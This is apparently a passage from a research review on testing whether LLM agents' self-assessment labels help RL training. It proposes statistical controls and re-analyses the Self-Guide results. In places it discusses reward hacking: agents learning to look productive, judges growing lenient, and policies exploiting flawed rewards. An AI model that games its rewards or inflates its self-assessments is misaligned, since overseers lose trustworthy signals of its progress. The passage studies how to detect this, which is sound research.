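The most direct test of a step's label is to measure whether the step changed the agent's chance of success. Researchers would restore the environment to its state just before the step and let the agent continue many times, then do the same from just after the step. If 32 of 64 attempts succeed from before the agent cleans the cloth and 51 of 64 from after, the success rate rises from 50 to about 80 percent. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is about 8 points, so the step very probably helped. With 16 attempts from each state, the standard error would be about 16 points, too large to tell clearly whether the step helped.

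Estimating the average change in success for each label takes fewer attempts per step. With 100 positive and 100 negative steps, and eight attempts from before and after each, the test takes 3,200 attempts. Sampling error from these attempts would give the average change for each label a standard error of at most 2.5 points. Positive steps should raise success more than neutral ones, and negative steps should lower it. The share of harmful steps that the agent calls positive matters more than overall accuracy, because training would reward those steps.

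Researchers need to evaluate sensible searches that find nothing, such as opening drawer 5, separately. They can compare such a search with other actions from the same state, averaging the results over several games with the cloth in different places.

This test suits text games, but not robots or agents with irreversible actions. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that robots can't return to an earlier state at will. In these cases, repeated attempts can be replaced by human step labels or by records in which someone has already located the mistake. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* used such records to test whether its step score could find the error in failed runs by teams of agents, and the score did nearly as well as a method trained for that purpose.

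Researchers can also check an internal reward without running new attempts, by comparing the share of positive labels in successes and failures from training. If an agent labels 80 percent of its steps positive in successes and 50 percent in failures, the labels contain information about the outcome. If the shares are 97 and 95 percent, they contain very little. This comparison can't show whether each label is right, but it can reveal a useless judge early.

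### Testing the guidance

If one fixed policy receives assessments from different versions of the agent, any gain can't be due to a better policy. The assessments could still help for reasons unrelated to judging progress, such as restating the task or giving the model more text to work with.

Researchers could test whether an agent benefits from the content of its self-assessments, or only from writing extra text before it acts, by training two agents. One would write an assessment before each action, and the other would restate its latest observation in the same number of words. Training them separately matters because an agent trained with assessments might do badly when they are replaced with other text.

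This control is especially important for Self-Guide because of its prompts. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the agent can leave its reasoning empty when choosing an action, but its assessment must always include a reason. Guidance may therefore help partly by making the agent reason at all. On WebShop, the action prompt already requires reasoning, yet guidance still added between 5.4 and 17.2 points after training. If the GRPO baseline used the same action prompt, extra reasoning is a less likely explanation there.

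### Testing the reward

To find out whether the labels improve training, researchers can give attempts the wrong labels. In Self-Guide, the labels would have to be swapped between attempts, because the method adds up the labels within each attempt and shuffling them there would change nothing. Each attempt's total could be replaced with the average label from another attempt in its group, multiplied by the original attempt's number of steps. This keeps the link between longer attempts and larger totals but removes the link between labels and behaviour. If training works equally well with the swapped labels, the agent's judgement didn't cause the gain.

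Random labels are a harsher control because, in a group of failed attempts, they would change the policy without giving it any information. An agent doesn't need Python for a household task, but these updates may happen to strengthen other useful habits it has. The conference page for *Spurious Rewards* recommends this kind of baseline as a routine control.

These two tests could show that the labels are useful, but not that the agent should produce them. To show that, researchers would train an external reward model on the outcomes of the same attempts, use it to score each step on the same scale, and add its scores on the same schedule. The agent's labels would have to produce a better policy than the external model's scores for the same amount of computation.

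Plain GRPO should also receive the same amount of computation, because the computation spent writing assessments could be used for more attempts. If an agent succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts, 43 percent of groups of eight contain no success, compared with 19 percent of groups of 16. Larger groups could therefore provide some of the benefit that the labels seem to add.

### Testing whether accuracy lasts

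Researchers should test whether the labels stay accurate by regularly comparing them with outcomes, using checks withheld from the judge. In Self-Guide, the success rate is a good check on the agent's behaviour, but the labels need to be compared with outcomes separately.

If the share of positive labels rises, the agent may have improved, its judgement may have become more lenient, or its useless steps may have become more convincing. Saved versions of the agent can help separate these causes. For example, the versions from training steps 40 and 70 could label the same stored attempts. If the later version gives more positive labels to the same steps, and continued attempts show that those steps didn't help, its judgement has become more lenient. If the earlier version gives more positive labels to recent failures than to old ones, the agent may have learned to look productive, as in Zhou's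 self-play experiment.

Zhou also proposes estimating the risk before training by multiplying the share of answers that are wrong by the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepts. For the 4B Qwen model, this gives 0.79 × 0.65 ≈ 0.51. An 8B Llama model accepted only 13 percent of its own wrong answers at the start, and its grades became less inflated during self-play. For an agent, the equivalent estimate would be the share of all steps that it wrongly labels positive.

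Training must also run long enough for problems to appear. Self-Guide's labels count toward the reward for 40 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable setup collapsed only after about 1,000 steps. A stronger test would keep the labels at full weight for several hundred steps after the outcome-only agent stops improving.

Training can also fail sooner with one model family than with another. In one comparison by He and colleagues, training on majority votes failed by step 40 for an 8B Llama base model, but not until about step 200 for a 1.5B Qwen base model. *Checking the Checkers* adds that a policy too weak to discover a flaw in its reward can't exploit it, and cites an 8B Llama model that resisted reward hacking when Qwen models of similar size didn't. A reward that seems safe with one model may therefore fail with another, especially a more capable one.

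### How Self-Guide does on these tests

Wang and colleagues ran the test with a fixed policy. They don't report how accurate the labels were, and they didn't compare against a trained external reward model or a text of equal length. All three of their models are from the Qwen family, so the results also need to be checked on another family. They don't mention repeated training runs, error bars or the number of test episodes.

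The published success rates suggest that each test on ALFWorld and WebShop used 128 episodes. All 18 rates after training on these two benchmarks match multiples of 1/128, once rounded. For example, 56.3 percent is 72 out of 128 and 96.9 percent is 124 out of 128. This pattern would be very unlikely by chance, although the ScienceWorld figures don't fit it.

For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n separate episodes, the standard error of the difference is

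√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Differences smaller than about two standard errors could easily be chance. The table applies the formula with n = 128.

| Model and benchmark | Full method over GRPO (points) | In standard errors | Reward over guidance alone (points) | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, ALFWorld | 17.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.7B, WebShop | 24.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
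| 4B, ALFWorld | 10.2 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 4B, WebShop | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 11.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 7B, WebShop | 14.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

The full method clearly beat GRPO in five of the six comparisons. The evidence for the internal reward is weaker, because adding it to guidance did not clearly beat guidance alone in any single comparison. Across all six, scores were an average of 4.8 points higher with the reward than with guidance alone, or about 2.5 standard errors, and they were also higher on ScienceWorld. So the reward probably helped the particular agents that Wang and colleagues trained.

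We can be less sure that it would help again, because the formula accounts only for the choice of test episodes, and two agents trained in the same way can also turn out differently. If training added another 3 points of variation to each result, about as much as RetroAgent's scores varied, the average gain would be only about 1.9 standard errors. But if all the methods were tested on the same 128 tasks, the comparisons could be more precise than the formula suggests.

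The timing results are also less certain than they look. On WebShop, rewarding the labels from the start scored 9.5 points lower than guidance alone, but with 128 episodes that is about 1.5 standard errors, which isn't firm evidence that early labels do harm. Rewarding them from the start and using the full schedule differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is better evidence that timing matters. However, the full schedule's 56.3 percent appears both as a validation result in this experiment and in the main results. Wang and colleagues may therefore have measured the method on the same tasks they used to compare schedules, which would favour the schedule they chose.

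The success rates in the fixed-policy test aren't all multiples of 1/128, but they would fit 100 episodes. With 100 episodes, the rise in success rate from 18 to 27 percent is only about 1.5 standard errors. The WebShop score, which gives partial credit, rose from 39.8 to 60.5. A score between 0 and 100 with mean m has a variance of at most m(100 − m), so this rise is at least about three standard errors with 100 separate episodes. The agent's assessments therefore seem to have become more useful, though perhaps more for partly correct purchases than for perfect ones.

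### The same tests for external reward models

External reward models should face the same tests, and several are easier to run on them. Developers can test a separate model on stored attempts and also freeze it while the policy changes. If its scores still rise, the cause must be a change in the policy's attempts, not more lenient scoring. A reward model that returns only numbers needs no control for the length of its text, although AdaPRA's written feedback would need one.

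Keeping a reward model accurate as the policy changes, with a reasonable number of attempts and amount of computation, is harder when the model is external. Its developers should count the attempts and computation used to train and update it, and report its accuracy on the policy's latest attempts.

Published work on external reward models also has gaps. Choudhury didn't compare AgentPRM with the same Llama model trained only on outcomes. RLAnything included an outcome-only comparison, but its ALFWorld and OSWorld policies were both Qwen models. Random step scores would be a useful control for either method, since a reward model's scores can also strengthen habits that a policy already has.

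| Test | What it shows | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome checks hidden from the judge, throughout training | Whether the reward rises without better results | Zhou and He and colleagues for internal rewards, Choudhury for an external one |
| Step labels compared with continued attempts | Whether the labels are accurate | Not run for Self-Guide. Xi and colleagues used continued attempts to train a judge |
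| Different guides with a fixed policy | Whether the guidance itself improves | Wang and colleagues |
| Neutral text of equal length | Whether the assessment matters or only the extra text | Not run for Self-Guide |
| Labels exchanged between attempts | Whether the gain depends on the agent's judgement | Not run for Self-Guide |
| Random rewards | Whether training helps without any information | Shao and colleagues, in mathematics |
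| External reward model with the same attempts and computation | Which source of reward trains a better agent | Not run for Self-Guide |
| Longer training | Whether the policy later exploits the reward | He and colleagues for internal rewards, Choudhury for an external one |
| Several model families | Whether the result depends on one kind of model | Shao and colleagues, He and colleagues and Zhou, but not for Self-Guide |
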